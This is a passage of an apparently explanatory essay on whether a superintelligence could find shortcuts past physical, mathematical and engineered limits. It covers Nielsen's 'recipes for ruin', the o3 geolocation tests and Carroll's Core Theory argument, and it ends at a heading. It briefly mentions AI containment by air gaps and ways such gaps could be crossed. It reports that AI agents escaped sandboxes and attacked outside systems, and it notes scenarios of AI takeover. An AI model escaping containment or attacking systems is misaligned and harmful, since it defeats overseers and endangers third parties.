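# Could a superintelligence find shortcuts around physical limits, and where would they have to be?

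## What would count as a shortcut around a physical limit

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, a shortcut is a way to get an effect at far lower cost than informed people think possible. A way to enrich uranium in a garage would count, but a solar panel whose price falls as expected would not, however cheap it becomes. Some writers expect a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to find shortcuts to effects that people today believe impossible or hugely expensive. Others think that physics, mathematics and the cost of experiments leave few to find.

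The question matters for catastrophic risk because defence plans assume that some things cannot be done. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that nuclear non-proliferation is at least plausible to enforce because weapons programmes need a great deal of capital and fissile material is hard to get. People trust encryption because they believe nobody has a fast method for solving certain mathematical problems. Some plans for confining a dangerous AI system assume that it cannot cross an air gap, a physical separation from every network. If one of these beliefs is false, the defence built on it fails, probably without warning, since few people guard a route they think is closed. Nielsen regards it as an open question whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap procedures for mass destruction that people have not yet been clever enough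 to find.

A superintelligence, as the term is used here, runs on physical hardware and obeys the laws of nature. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers the extreme case of a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computation and memory, limited only by physical law. This case is useful to a sceptic because no weaker system could do anything that this one could not.

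People who fear superintelligence accept the same constraint. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would probably end humanity. *Resources for Chapter 6*, in the book's online supplement, lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections that the book answers. Another page there, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, compares transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand switching steps in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think about 10,000 times faster than a person (a billion divided by a thousand, then by a hundred). This calculation requires no new physics, but it covers only the speed of thought, not how much fast thinking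 could achieve in the world.

The dispute is therefore about how far people's understanding of the laws, and of what they permit, is wrong or incomplete. A reader's comment under the forum post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) says that nobody can break the true laws, by definition, but the equations that humans write down may not match them. The commenter would not be shocked if even thermodynamics turned out to be an artefact of human models. Thermodynamics is an odd choice to doubt, because it survived both relativity and quantum mechanics nearly intact. The physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts, by contrast, complains that extreme AI scenarios concentrate on what is logically possible and neglect what is physically possible (Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*). A machine's design can be logically consistent even if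 no arrangement of matter would make it work.

### Four kinds of limit

Some limits are laws of nature. Crane (2010), in *Stardrives and Spinoza*, gives the example of thermodynamics, which taught engineers both how to build heat engines and how efficient they can ever be. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_h and releases waste heat at T_c can turn at most 1 − T_c/T_h of the heat it takes in into work, with both temperatures in kelvin. For steam at 800 K and surroundings at 300 K, the maximum is 62.5 per cent, no matter who designs the engine. Getting past this kind of limit would require new physics, because the law as currently stated would have to be wrong somewhere.

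The AISafety.info answer *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* notes that extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity until physicists found conditions in which it failed. It suggests that a superintelligence that found a similar discrepancy might do things now thought impossible. The example supports this suggestion only partly, because a revision of physics can also rule out things previously thought possible. Newton's mechanics had no maximum speed, for example, and relativity introduced one.

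Other limits are mathematical theorems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. More intelligence cannot overcome a valid proof, but it may help a great deal where the proof's premises don't hold. For example, sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes, in the worst case, at least about 18.5 million comparisons (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000 factorial). That theorem covers only sorting by comparison. A method that puts numbers into bins by one digit at a time can sort a million six-digit numbers in six passes without comparing any two of them. Such shortcuts are better algorithms, and they usually work by solving the cases that come up in practice or by accepting an approximate answer.

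The limits that engineers run into are mostly of another type. They follow from a law plus assumptions about materials, methods or conditions, and they no longer hold if one of those assumptions fails, so they can fairly be called assumed limits. The energy use of today's computers is an example. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy (the Landauer limit), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt could power more than 3 × 10^20 erasures a second. Today's computers are very far from that limit, as the researcher Anders Sandberg remarked on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Their energy use depends on how people currently build chips, and hardly on the second law.

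A shortcut past an assumed limit is an unnoticed consequence of known physics. The equations are already in the textbooks, but nobody has worked out what they imply for a particular arrangement of matter. For example, Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, but nobody built a working laser until 1960.

Other limits are rules of systems that people made, such as file permissions, contracts and prison regulations. Nature does not enforce these rules. A shortcut around them is a flaw in the system, and using one requires no new science. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* gives the example of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who remained a major drug trafficker while in prison. Readers objected that his brother ran the business and that Guzmán's associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the staff, so the story is more about money and connections than brilliance. The objection is fair,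 but the case still illustrates the type, because Guzmán got around the prison's rules without getting through its walls. In a more direct example from 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, and attacked outside computer systems.

Real barriers usually combine several kinds of limit. An air gap depends on a law of nature, that a signal needs a physical carrier. It also depends on an engineering assumption, that nobody can turn the computer's own heat, sound or radio noise into such a carrier, and on a human rule, that no employee carries data across on a memory stick. Proving that one of these holds does little to show that the others do. People in this debate sometimes talk past each other partly because they use the word "shortcut" both for finding flaws in software, which hardly anyone doubts a superintelligence would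 do, and for faster-than-light travel, which very few people would bet on.

### Mistaking an assumed limit for a law

People often assume that a limit lies where their own abilities end. An example is GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where on Earth a Google Street View picture was taken. In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, then a current OpenAI model, had named the exact Californian beach in a photograph that showed little more than sand, surf and grey sky. Some readers decided that it must have cheated, perhaps by reading hidden data in the image file or tracing her internet address.

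In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, the blogger Scott Alexander tested whether the AI model o3 could tell where photographs were taken. Apart from one Street View image, he used old personal photographs that had never been online. He took screenshots and re-saved them to remove any hidden data, and flipped them left to right. For a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 picked the right region and was about 110 miles off. For a heap of rocks with an imaginary country's flag, it correctly chose a spot just north-east of Gorak Shep in Nepal.

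It also located some photographs wrongly. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and a California college room at a university in Ohio. Given a photograph showing only brown river water, it ranked the correct river, the Mekong, fourth. When Alexander told it the year of the photograph, it ranked the Mekong first, but its guess at the exact spot was still more than a thousand miles off.

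If two places produce the same pixels, nothing can tell them apart from the pixels alone. That limit is close to a theorem, but the readers who suspected cheating had assumed a much stricter one. We can't tell from six pictures exactly where the limit lies, because o3's miss on the lawn may mean that the information was absent or only that o3 could not use it. Difficulty also didn't follow human intuition, since o3 did worse on a full view of Alexander's old house than on the empty plain.

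Much of what looked like magic was within human reach. Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr expert, lost only narrowly to o3, although Alexander thought Patterson's pictures were too easy to show a difference between them. According to *Intelligence Is Not Magic*, the professional player Trevor Rainbolt correctly identified Indonesia from a photograph of plain blue sky, but a commenter warns that the video of his feats is heavily cherry-picked.

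Alexander ran the test with a larger dispute in mind, about whether a superintelligence could do things that people cannot even imagine. Some writers compare people to a chimpanzee that may feel safe from humans in a tree because it cannot conceive of ladders or helicopters. The sober reply, as he describes it, is that humans can at least imagine starships they cannot build, so perhaps nothing remains that is as unforeseeable to them as the helicopter is to the chimpanzee. The result calmed him slightly, because o3 seemed to work from cues that a person can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. He was not sure whether this calmer view was saner or whether surprises always feel this way afterwards.

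### Where the talk of "cheat codes" comes from

Forum discussions of AI risk sometimes describe shortcuts as "cheat codes in reality", borrowing a term from video games. Strictly speaking, a cheat code is a word or button sequence that developers put into a game, often for testing, to give the player benefits such as extra lives. An exploit takes advantage of something the developers never intended. In *Skyrim*, shopkeepers notice theft by sight, so a player who puts a bucket over a shopkeeper's head can empty the shop. In *Super Mario World*, players worked out how to write chosen values into the console's memory using only moves in the game, then make the processor run those values as instructions.

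During an exploit, the console still executes its program exactly. The designers were wrong about what their rules together allow. The comparison with physics therefore suits exploits much better than cheat codes, which a designer has to plant. That the world might literally be a program with flaws is a separate and more speculative claim.

A darker version of the thought appears in Yudkowsky's science-fiction story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, an officer called the Ship's Confessor asks his commander to suppose that the ancient Greeks could have made the equivalent of nuclear weapons from materials lying around. The commander agrees that history "would have been shorter". The Confessor then asks how anyone knows that physics does not permit such weapons. A physicist who noticed an easy way to cause enormous destruction would be unlikely to announce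 it, so the public record might look the same whether or not such weapons are possible. In the story, physicists had in fact covered up knowledge that they thought too dangerous for humanity.

The strength of the argument depends on how many people would have made the discovery. Suppose each independent discoverer keeps quiet with probability 0.9. Three discoverers will all stay silent about 73 per cent of the time, but fifty will all stay silent only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Public silence is therefore weak evidence against a weapon that very few people could discover, but strong evidence against one that any competent chemist would discover. A superintelligence matters to the argument because it might find recipes that are hard to discover but easy to follow.

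### The positions

One view is that human knowledge covers so little of what physics permits that a much better mind would almost inevitably find powerful shortcuts. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* replies that such a mind would still need an energy industry and engines within the Carnot limit, so its inventions would probably look familiar. Heninger and Johnson argue that in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially, even unlimited intelligence could not predict far ahead. Related arguments hold that experiments take time and money, and that thinking cannot replace them. A more speculative view treats reality as a program whose flaws an inhabitant might exploit. A final argument is that any agent has limited energy, time, matter and computation, so the shortcuts it could find and use must lie in a restricted region, which people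 could start searching first.

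## The case that a superintelligence would find powerful shortcuts

People who expect a superintelligence to find powerful shortcuts usually begin with how little earlier societies could foresee. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of cooling a house in the eleventh century. A clever person of the time might run cold river water over nearby surfaces, and the neighbours would see at once why it worked. They would not have understood a drawing of an air conditioner, which cools a room by evaporating a fluid at low pressure indoors, where it absorbs heat, then compressing the vapour so that it condenses outdoors and releases the heat. Someone who did not know how a fluid's temperature depends on its pressure could have copied the design correctly and still not expected it to cool the room.

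Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this advantage over an observer if it knows facts that the observer doesn't, and can use them to make plans that the observer would not recognise in advance as good ones. Someone who loses to a chess computer knows all the rules and can replay the game afterwards to see how the winning moves worked, but the medieval householder doesn't know one of the rules.

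A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, generalizes from this example. People in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain. Every earlier generation had a badly incomplete picture of nature, so it would be odd if ours were the first to know its true laws. A superintelligence would also have a better mind than the people trying to contain it.

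Yudkowsky and Soares make a more careful version of the argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the inventions of the next hundred years. (Nobody in 1850 knew about electrons, radioactivity or atomic nuclei, so even a very good guesser could not have predicted transistors or reactors.) But they add that such a scientist would not have been helpless. Charles Babbage, Ada Lovelace, Alan Turing and others worked out much of the theory of computers before anyone could build a good one.

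Their best example of foresight is a lecture the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. Feynman estimated that all the books ever written contained about 10^15 bits. If each bit took 100 atoms, they would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. Engineers spent the following decades moving towards his figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares reason about future machines in the same way. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can copy themselves in less than a day, so such factories are possible. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, will assemble almost any protein from coded instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares then turn to calculations of how much further a designer could go. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas sketched an artificial red blood cell,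 a tiny diamond or corundum tank holding oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres, a hundredth of the pressure he thought it could stand. By his figures it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that this exact design would have problems, but they conclude from it that biology is far from the physical limits.

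The argument from unknown rules therefore comes in two versions. In one, the shortcuts depend on new laws of nature, as the air conditioner would seem to for someone in the eleventh century. In the other, they depend only on unnoticed consequences of known laws, which is much easier to defend. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over an open line. Its inventors in the 1970s needed no new physics or experiments, because the possibility was already implicit in existing ideas about computation.

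Some people who share this outlook see all of life and civilisation as built on exploited regularities in nature. Early cells used a quirk of chemistry to store instructions in chains of nucleotides, and later ones came to take energy from sunlight. People found that burning coal boils water, that steam can turn a wheel, that a wheel with magnets and wire can produce electricity, and that electricity run through treated silicon can do arithmetic. Each trick relies on earlier ones, and the laws of nature have never changed to stop any of them. On this view, there is no reason to think that humans have already found them all. Proponents often include fraud, computer intrusion and disease, which exploit systems that people or bodies have built. Those examples show that built systems have flaws, but they are not evidence about what physics allows.

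### Destructive capabilities latent in nature

Nielsen (2024), a physicist who used to work on quantum computing, worries about discoveries like the one behind the Hiroshima bomb. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* asks readers to imagine how that bomb would look to someone who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when somebody brings them together in the right way. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, called the project a foolish mistake and said, as an expert in explosives, that the bomb would never go off.

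Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which release energy by rearranging the electrons of atoms. Splitting the nuclei of a kilogram of uranium-235 through complete fission releases about 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. This is consistent with conservation of energy, because the energy was already in the nuclei. Only a few decades earlier, almost nobody had suspected that it was there or that people could get it out.

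Nielsen argues that other destructive capabilities are probably latent in nature, as fire and the atomic bomb were, and that only our present level of understanding keeps us from them. He notes in *Which Future?* (2026) that even the people who built nuclear weapons missed one, as they learned when an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 released two and a half times the expected energy. Neither fire nor the atomic bomb is a recipe for ruin, since fire has not destroyed humanity and a bomb takes a large programme to build. But Nielsen thinks both come close enough to make the idea of one believable, and fire might have been one if the air had contained much more oxygen.

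Nielsen keeps the question separate from doubts about AI by imagining an oracle that knows everything. Is there an easy recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month could use to build a device that destroys the world, without anyone becoming suspicious? The answer depends on physics and existing technology, not on whether anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

Whoever starts a destructive process does not have to supply all of its energy, so a teenager's limited access to energy would not rule out destruction on this scale. A match can burn down a forest because the energy is in the trees. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a seed crystal of an invented form of ice, solid at room temperature, makes all the water it touches freeze into the same form, and so freezes the oceans. It needs no large energy source because it only rearranges water into another form with similar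 energy. Pathogens spread using the energy and materials of their hosts. Conservation of energy therefore limits the total effect, but puts little limit on how small the trigger could be.

A superintelligence might not find a recipe even if one exists. Nielsen accepts that the gap between present knowledge and complete knowledge is probably enormous, so even a system that greatly sped up science might leave the worst recipes undiscovered for a long time. He says people would have to hope that no recipe exists, that superintelligences can't find it, that safeguards keep it from human users, or that nobody who gets it would be both willing and able to use it. He strongly doubts each of these. His intuition is that recipes exist and that a near-future superintelligence could find them, and in *Which Future?* he calls this both distressing and very likely.

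### How vulnerable is the world?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. States currently can't reliably stop every individual, or one another, from doing something dangerous, and among billions of people a few would want to cause mass destruction.

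Bostrom's main thought experiment is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but before anyone had done the physics, no one could be sure that a bomb would require such a large effort. If a cheap process using common materials had worked, governments could not have limited the bomb to a few states, and it is hard to see how cities would have survived.

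Nielsen thinks we should ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, not whether the hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 biological engineering is bringing world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups at much lower cost.

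Whether a shortcut is dangerous depends partly on existing defences and on the order in which people invented things. The same pathogen might devastate one population and be harmless in another that is already immune, and a missile is less useful if a working shield came first. Nielsen makes an exception for what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against under any circumstances. One example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. Easily made self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere seem plausible to him.

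He also rejects the idea that humanity must eventually draw every ball. The number of possible designs grows so fast as technology advances that people will invent almost none of them, however long they search. People therefore have some choice about which directions to explore. It is also less obvious that any searcher, however intelligent, would find a particular recipe unless it is near something the searcher already wants.

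### Why nobody offers a worked example

Sceptics often ask for one concrete shortcut a superintelligence might use. Nielsen thinks three "persuasion paradoxes" make it impossible to satisfy them properly.

The best evidence for a recipe for ruin would be the recipe itself, with steps that others could check, but publishing it would create the danger. A convincing warning would also tend to prevent what it warned of. If physicists around 1940 had shown publicly that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. And if a person can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so no example that people can give shows what only a superintelligence could do.

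Nielsen thinks the paradoxes would hold even if the worry were nonsense, and that they hinder sceptics too, who can't inspect and rule out routes that no human has thought of. He thinks people fall back on intuitions from their training. Physicists and chemists have seen how many improbable things matter can do. He suspects that many economists have little feeling for this, just as physicists have a poor feeling for scarcity. He says he won't argue in detail for his own belief that recipes for ruin are likely, since that would mean conveying a whole scientific culture. His account of intuitions may well explain why experts disagree, but it gives readers outside that culture very little basis for judging whether he is right.

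The paradoxes also have more exceptions than Nielsen's summary suggests. A dangerous argument can persuade the people who matter without being made public. Nielsen himself recalls that Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did this when they approached President Roosevelt with specific claims about which materials would undergo fission, why the reaction would run away and what American institutions should do. Answers are also often much easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product can be beyond any known method. A person could therefore confirm some discoveries that only a superintelligence could have made, and could do so in harmless fields.

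### Danger without exotic shortcuts

Many people who worry about superintelligence think the argument about shortcuts is unnecessary, because ordinary abilities would be dangerous enough. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would probably develop something at least as powerful as advanced nanotechnology, but they write that this guess is not critical to their book's case. They deliberately avoid assuming, in the takeover story in the book's second part, that the AI can build things atom by atom. In an online debate about nanotechnology, one participant who thought extreme capabilities were quite possible said they hardly mattered, because weaker AIs would already have made humanity obsolete.

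*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, by the pseudonymous blogger Expertium, argues that people are too quick to call an ability impossible. Besides the geography player and the imprisoned drug trafficker, it cites the artist Stephen Wiltshire, who drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows on the buildings. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten opponents at once blindfolded. Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator, used only a telephone to persuade two armed bank robbers to surrender. Expertium argues that if human brains can do this, an artificial general intelligence should be able to do things that look far stranger.

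Readers of the forum version of *Intelligence Is Not Magic* reasonably objected that most of these feats came from years of practice in a narrow field, and that some are easy to copy without much intelligence. A camera records a skyline better than Wiltshire, and a chess program can beat any number of opponents without seeing a board. One reader said that secretly having both abilities would let him cheat at chess but not make him an emperor. Another suggested that Voss may only have talked the robbers into acting in their own interest, since robbers surrounded by police usually do best to surrender.

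The best reply in that discussion was that a single AI system could be a top negotiator, programmer, chemist and strategist at once, which no human is, and that its operators could run thousands of copies of it. Another reader objected that companies and governments already combine many people's skills. The answer was that an organisation can't copy its best employee, gets at most sixteen hours a day from that person, and can't make anyone think faster. An AI could have all these advantages without any new effect in physics.

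GeoGuessr also shows that machine abilities can be uneven, and that a narrow system can be superhuman at one task without being superintelligent. A commenter cited a benchmark on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, averaged 4,085 points out of 5,000 per picture. Expertium put the professional player Trevor Rainbolt at 4,700 to 4,800. The same commenter said that programs trained only for this game had been far better than Rainbolt for years.

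*AI and Cheap Weapons* similarly argues that narrow systems specialised in biology or robotics could help make superweapons cheap, such as swarms of autonomous drones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists drones and biological weapons alongside destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated, so it draws on both forms of the argument. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger does not depend on a machine rebelling, because even a perfectly obedient system would give its users great power and make dangerous technologies easier to build. He thinks people often mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a machine rebellion implausible.

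The main attraction of the weaker form is that it could hold even if no exotic shortcut exists. For the same reason, it can't support the stronger form. Even if AI could defeat humanity with hacking, bribery and drones, that would not show whether uranium enrichment could be cheap. The weaker form also has its own premises, for example that defenders would not use similar systems effectively. According to a review of the book in Lawfare, a law and national security outlet, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Finding out whether shortcuts exist would not settle this either.

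### Does the record of surprises support an induction?

The list includes air conditioners, aeroplanes and atomic bombs because they all worked. A fair test would start from everything that informed people thought impossible at some date and ask how much of it anyone has since achieved. That test would also cover perpetual-motion machines and squaring the circle (constructing a square of the same area as a given circle with ruler and compass). The Academy of Sciences in Paris decided in 1775 to stop examining proposals for either. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle, and no perpetual-motion machine has ever worked.

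The reasons behind a claim of impossibility matter too. *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* separates scientists whose pessimism followed from the best models of the time from those who more or less made it up, as with heavier-than-air flight, which birds already showed was possible. Well-founded pessimism seems to have failed much less often. The author could think of only one famous case of such a failure before considering Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of nuclear weapons at ten per cent. The post suggests that even Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, because nuclear weapons came close to being impossible.

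Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is an example of such a failure. He put it at some tens of millions of years because no energy source he knew of could have kept the Sun shining for longer. Nuclear fusion was still unknown, and the true age is about 4.6 billion years. Nobody seems to have counted the cases, and one person's memory of the famous ones can't replace a count. Still, the difference suggests that the record should lower our trust in casual claims of impossibility much more than in careful ones.

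Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem by attaching conditions to their own induction. They write that technological sceptics have often been right that an invention was further off than enthusiasts hoped. But sceptics have tended to be wrong that it would never come, if the task was concrete, any method would do, and the laws of physics were known to permit it. Aircraft fit this pattern well, since thousands of designs failed but one success was enough to prove the sceptics wrong.

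But nobody knows whether physics permits an unknown shortcut, so the last condition is missing. And an invention that works may not be cheap. Alchemists wanted to turn base metals into gold, and chemists later concluded that no chemical process could do it. Physicists have since made gold from other elements in particle accelerators, but at a cost vastly greater than the gold is worth, and nobody has found a cheap way to do it. In the nanotechnology debate, a critic who was himself running a company to build nanotech machines similarly objected that arguing from existing inventions relies on hindsight, since a physically possible machine may have no accessible path leading to it from present technology.

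People who expect shortcuts can reply that a low success rate is still alarming. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to a catastrophic effect, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 64 per cent (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). This is a serious argument, and a long list of failed inventions doesn't refute it, but it depends on the routes being independent. Twenty designs for a perpetual-motion machine have no better chance than one, because the same law rules them all out. The calculation has some force for twenty ways to enrich uranium more cheaply, because each might fail for a different reason.

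People have also foreseen more than the usual examples suggest. According to *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, Szilard saw the destructive potential of a nuclear chain reaction as soon as he thought of it. In the mid-1930s, some years before anyone discovered fission, he filed his patent in a way that kept it secret from the Nazis. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth and came within 2°C, without modern climate theory or data. Both men worked from physics that was new or incomplete but broadly correct. Nobody in 1850 could have done what Szilard did, but by 1934 one well-informed person could, although most experts still could not.

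The history gives good reason to think that known laws still have important consequences nobody has noticed, and that most experts would deny some of them today. It gives much weaker reason to expect new laws that matter under accessible conditions. Nielsen's fear depends on how many of the unnoticed consequences are cheap and destructive, and the history provides almost no evidence about that.

### Can the claim fail a test?

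If nobody can name a shortcut that only a superintelligence could find, then failing to name one is not evidence against the claim that such shortcuts exist. But the claim that physics allows an easy route to catastrophe has a well-known logical defect, because one example would prove it but no finite search could refute it. The claim that a teapot orbits the Sun has the same defect, and people don't usually take that claim seriously just because it can't be refuted.

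*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* offers a partial answer, which is to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited instead of trying to predict what will happen. This is sensible when planning a defence. If a secure facility depends on the assumption that no signal can leave it, its designers need a reason to believe that, and not knowing of a way to send one is a poor reason. But the approach is not much help in deciding what to expect, because physics allows many things that we have no reason to think will happen.

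The claim plainly fails in some domains. According to *Strong uncontainability*, the main type of argument against it is that a domain seems to be well understood. In noughts and crosses, the simplest case, a careful player can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could beat that player only by acting outside the game, for example by distracting them. Arbital stresses that every game and every computer is part of the much more complicated real world. So the claim is weakest where people know all the rules and can check all the moves, and strongest in areas like human psychology, where they know few of the rules.

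Arbital's definition also suggests an experiment. Researchers could show experts a working design that a system has found, mixed with designs that don't work, and see whether the experts can pick it out without being told the result. The comparison with the air conditioner would look weak if they consistently could, even for the system's best inventions, and much stronger if they did no better than chance and then couldn't explain the result after seeing it work. Scott Alexander's photograph test of o3 came out somewhere in between, because the result was astonishing at first but understandable afterwards.

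The most helpful step for people who expect shortcuts would be to predict an effect, a price and a date, and leave the method open. They could do this despite the persuasion paradoxes. For example, they could predict that "within five years of the first superintelligence, someone will know how to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium for less than a million dollars." Writing that prediction doesn't require superhuman insight or reveal a recipe, and the prediction could turn out to be false.

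## The case that known physics leaves little room

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that we already know all the laws of physics underlying everyday life. If he is right, no undiscovered force will give a superintelligence an easy way to enrich uranium or get a signal out of a sealed room, because any force strong enough to help would already have shown up in experiments. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing the laws of particles helps much with psychology or economics.

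These laws make up what physicist Frank Wilczek calls the Core Theory. It combines the Standard Model, which covers all known particles and the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, with Einstein's general relativity for places where gravity is weak. Gravity is weak in this sense nearly everywhere except around black holes, in the very early universe and perhaps near neutron stars.

According to Carroll, nature at low enough energies follows the rules of quantum field theory, in which particles are vibrations of fields that fill space. The Core Theory is a theory of this type, and it agrees with every experiment so far under everyday conditions. It could still be wrong under those conditions if the known fields behave differently from what the equations predict, or if there are undiscovered fields. Carroll argues that neither error could be large enough to matter.

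### Could the known fields behave differently?

Carroll points out that people couldn't tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail. It might have broken down for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and they had to find out by observation.

The Core Theory is different because it is an effective field theory. Physicists construct such a theory to work up to some energy per particle, the cutoff, and leave out whatever happens above it. Kenneth Wilson showed in the 1970s why this works. Unknown heavy particles affect low-energy events only by shifting quantities such as masses and charges, which people can measure anyway, and by adding extra terms that shrink as the energy falls. For one simple field φ, the potential energy looks like this:

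½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + c₅φ⁵/Λ + c₆φ⁶/Λ² + …

Here m is the particle's mass, Λ is the cutoff and the c's are plain numbers that physicists expect to be around one. Carroll sets Λ at 10^11 electronvolts (eV) because experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) have explored collisions between individual particles up to about that energy. Chemistry involves a few electronvolts per particle. With φ at 10 eV and coefficients around one, the ratio of the φ⁶ term to the φ⁴ term is about φ²/Λ², or 10^-20. The φ⁶ term could noticeably affect chemistry only if its coefficient were many orders of magnitude larger than expected.

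Nuclear reactions are more energetic but also well inside the tested range. Fusing deuterium with tritium releases about 1.8 × 10^7 eV. To leave a margin, Carroll puts the upper edge of everyday life at 10^9 eV, which is still a hundred times below the cutoff. The cutoff applies to the energy of each particle, not of the whole object, so even a speeding bullet is far below it, with only about 0.01 eV of kinetic energy per proton.

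This is also the best answer to the story of Lord Kelvin and the Sun. In Kelvin's time nobody had done experiments at the energies that hold nuclei together, so he had no good grounds for ruling out an energy source there. Physicists have since done experiments at energies thousands of times higher than those of nuclear fusion.

The expectation that the coefficients are around one is a weaker part of the argument. Similar reasoning fails badly for the energy of empty space and the mass of the Higgs boson, which are both far smaller than it suggests. But a shortcut would need a coefficient far larger than expected, which would be much easier to detect than one far smaller.

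### Could there be unknown particles or forces?

Suppose an unknown particle X could exert a force on electrons. In quantum field theory, the rule for how X bounces off an electron also fixes how often an electron and its antiparticle annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Physicists call this crossing symmetry. So if a particle interacts noticeably with ordinary matter and isn't too heavy, a collider can make it.

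Experiments can detect a new particle indirectly. The Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak force, decays faster if there are more kinds of particle for it to decay into, and this widens the spread of its measured energy. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used that spread to count the kinds of light neutrino and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which leaves almost no room for any beyond the three known ones. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than half the Z's mass interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos hardly interact with matter, since about 10^21 of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly one hits an atom.

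A particle heavier than about 10^11 eV might be out of reach of colliders. But astronomers know roughly how much dark matter there is near the Sun, and the total mass of stable unknown particles there can't exceed it. If each particle has a mass of 10^11 eV, a litre of space contains at most three of them, compared with about 3 × 10^25 molecules in a litre of water.

A very light particle could go undetected in colliders and still produce a force between large objects, as gravity does. Physicists look for such a fifth force by measuring the pull between objects made of different materials. Any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, and beyond a millimetre it must be at least a thousand times weaker. The limits are much looser at shorter range, and at a micrometre a force a billion times as strong as gravity could still be undiscovered. Such a force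 would have about 10^-27 of the strength of electromagnetism, so the ordinary electrical forces between atoms would be far stronger.

The history of technology is consistent with this view. According to Carroll, the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. Engineers have since made enormous progress by arranging known particles in cleverer ways, and even quantum computers rely on laws that physicists have known for well over half a century. Undiscovered particles probably either take a multi-billion-dollar accelerator to produce and decay almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate.

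### Gaps at the edges

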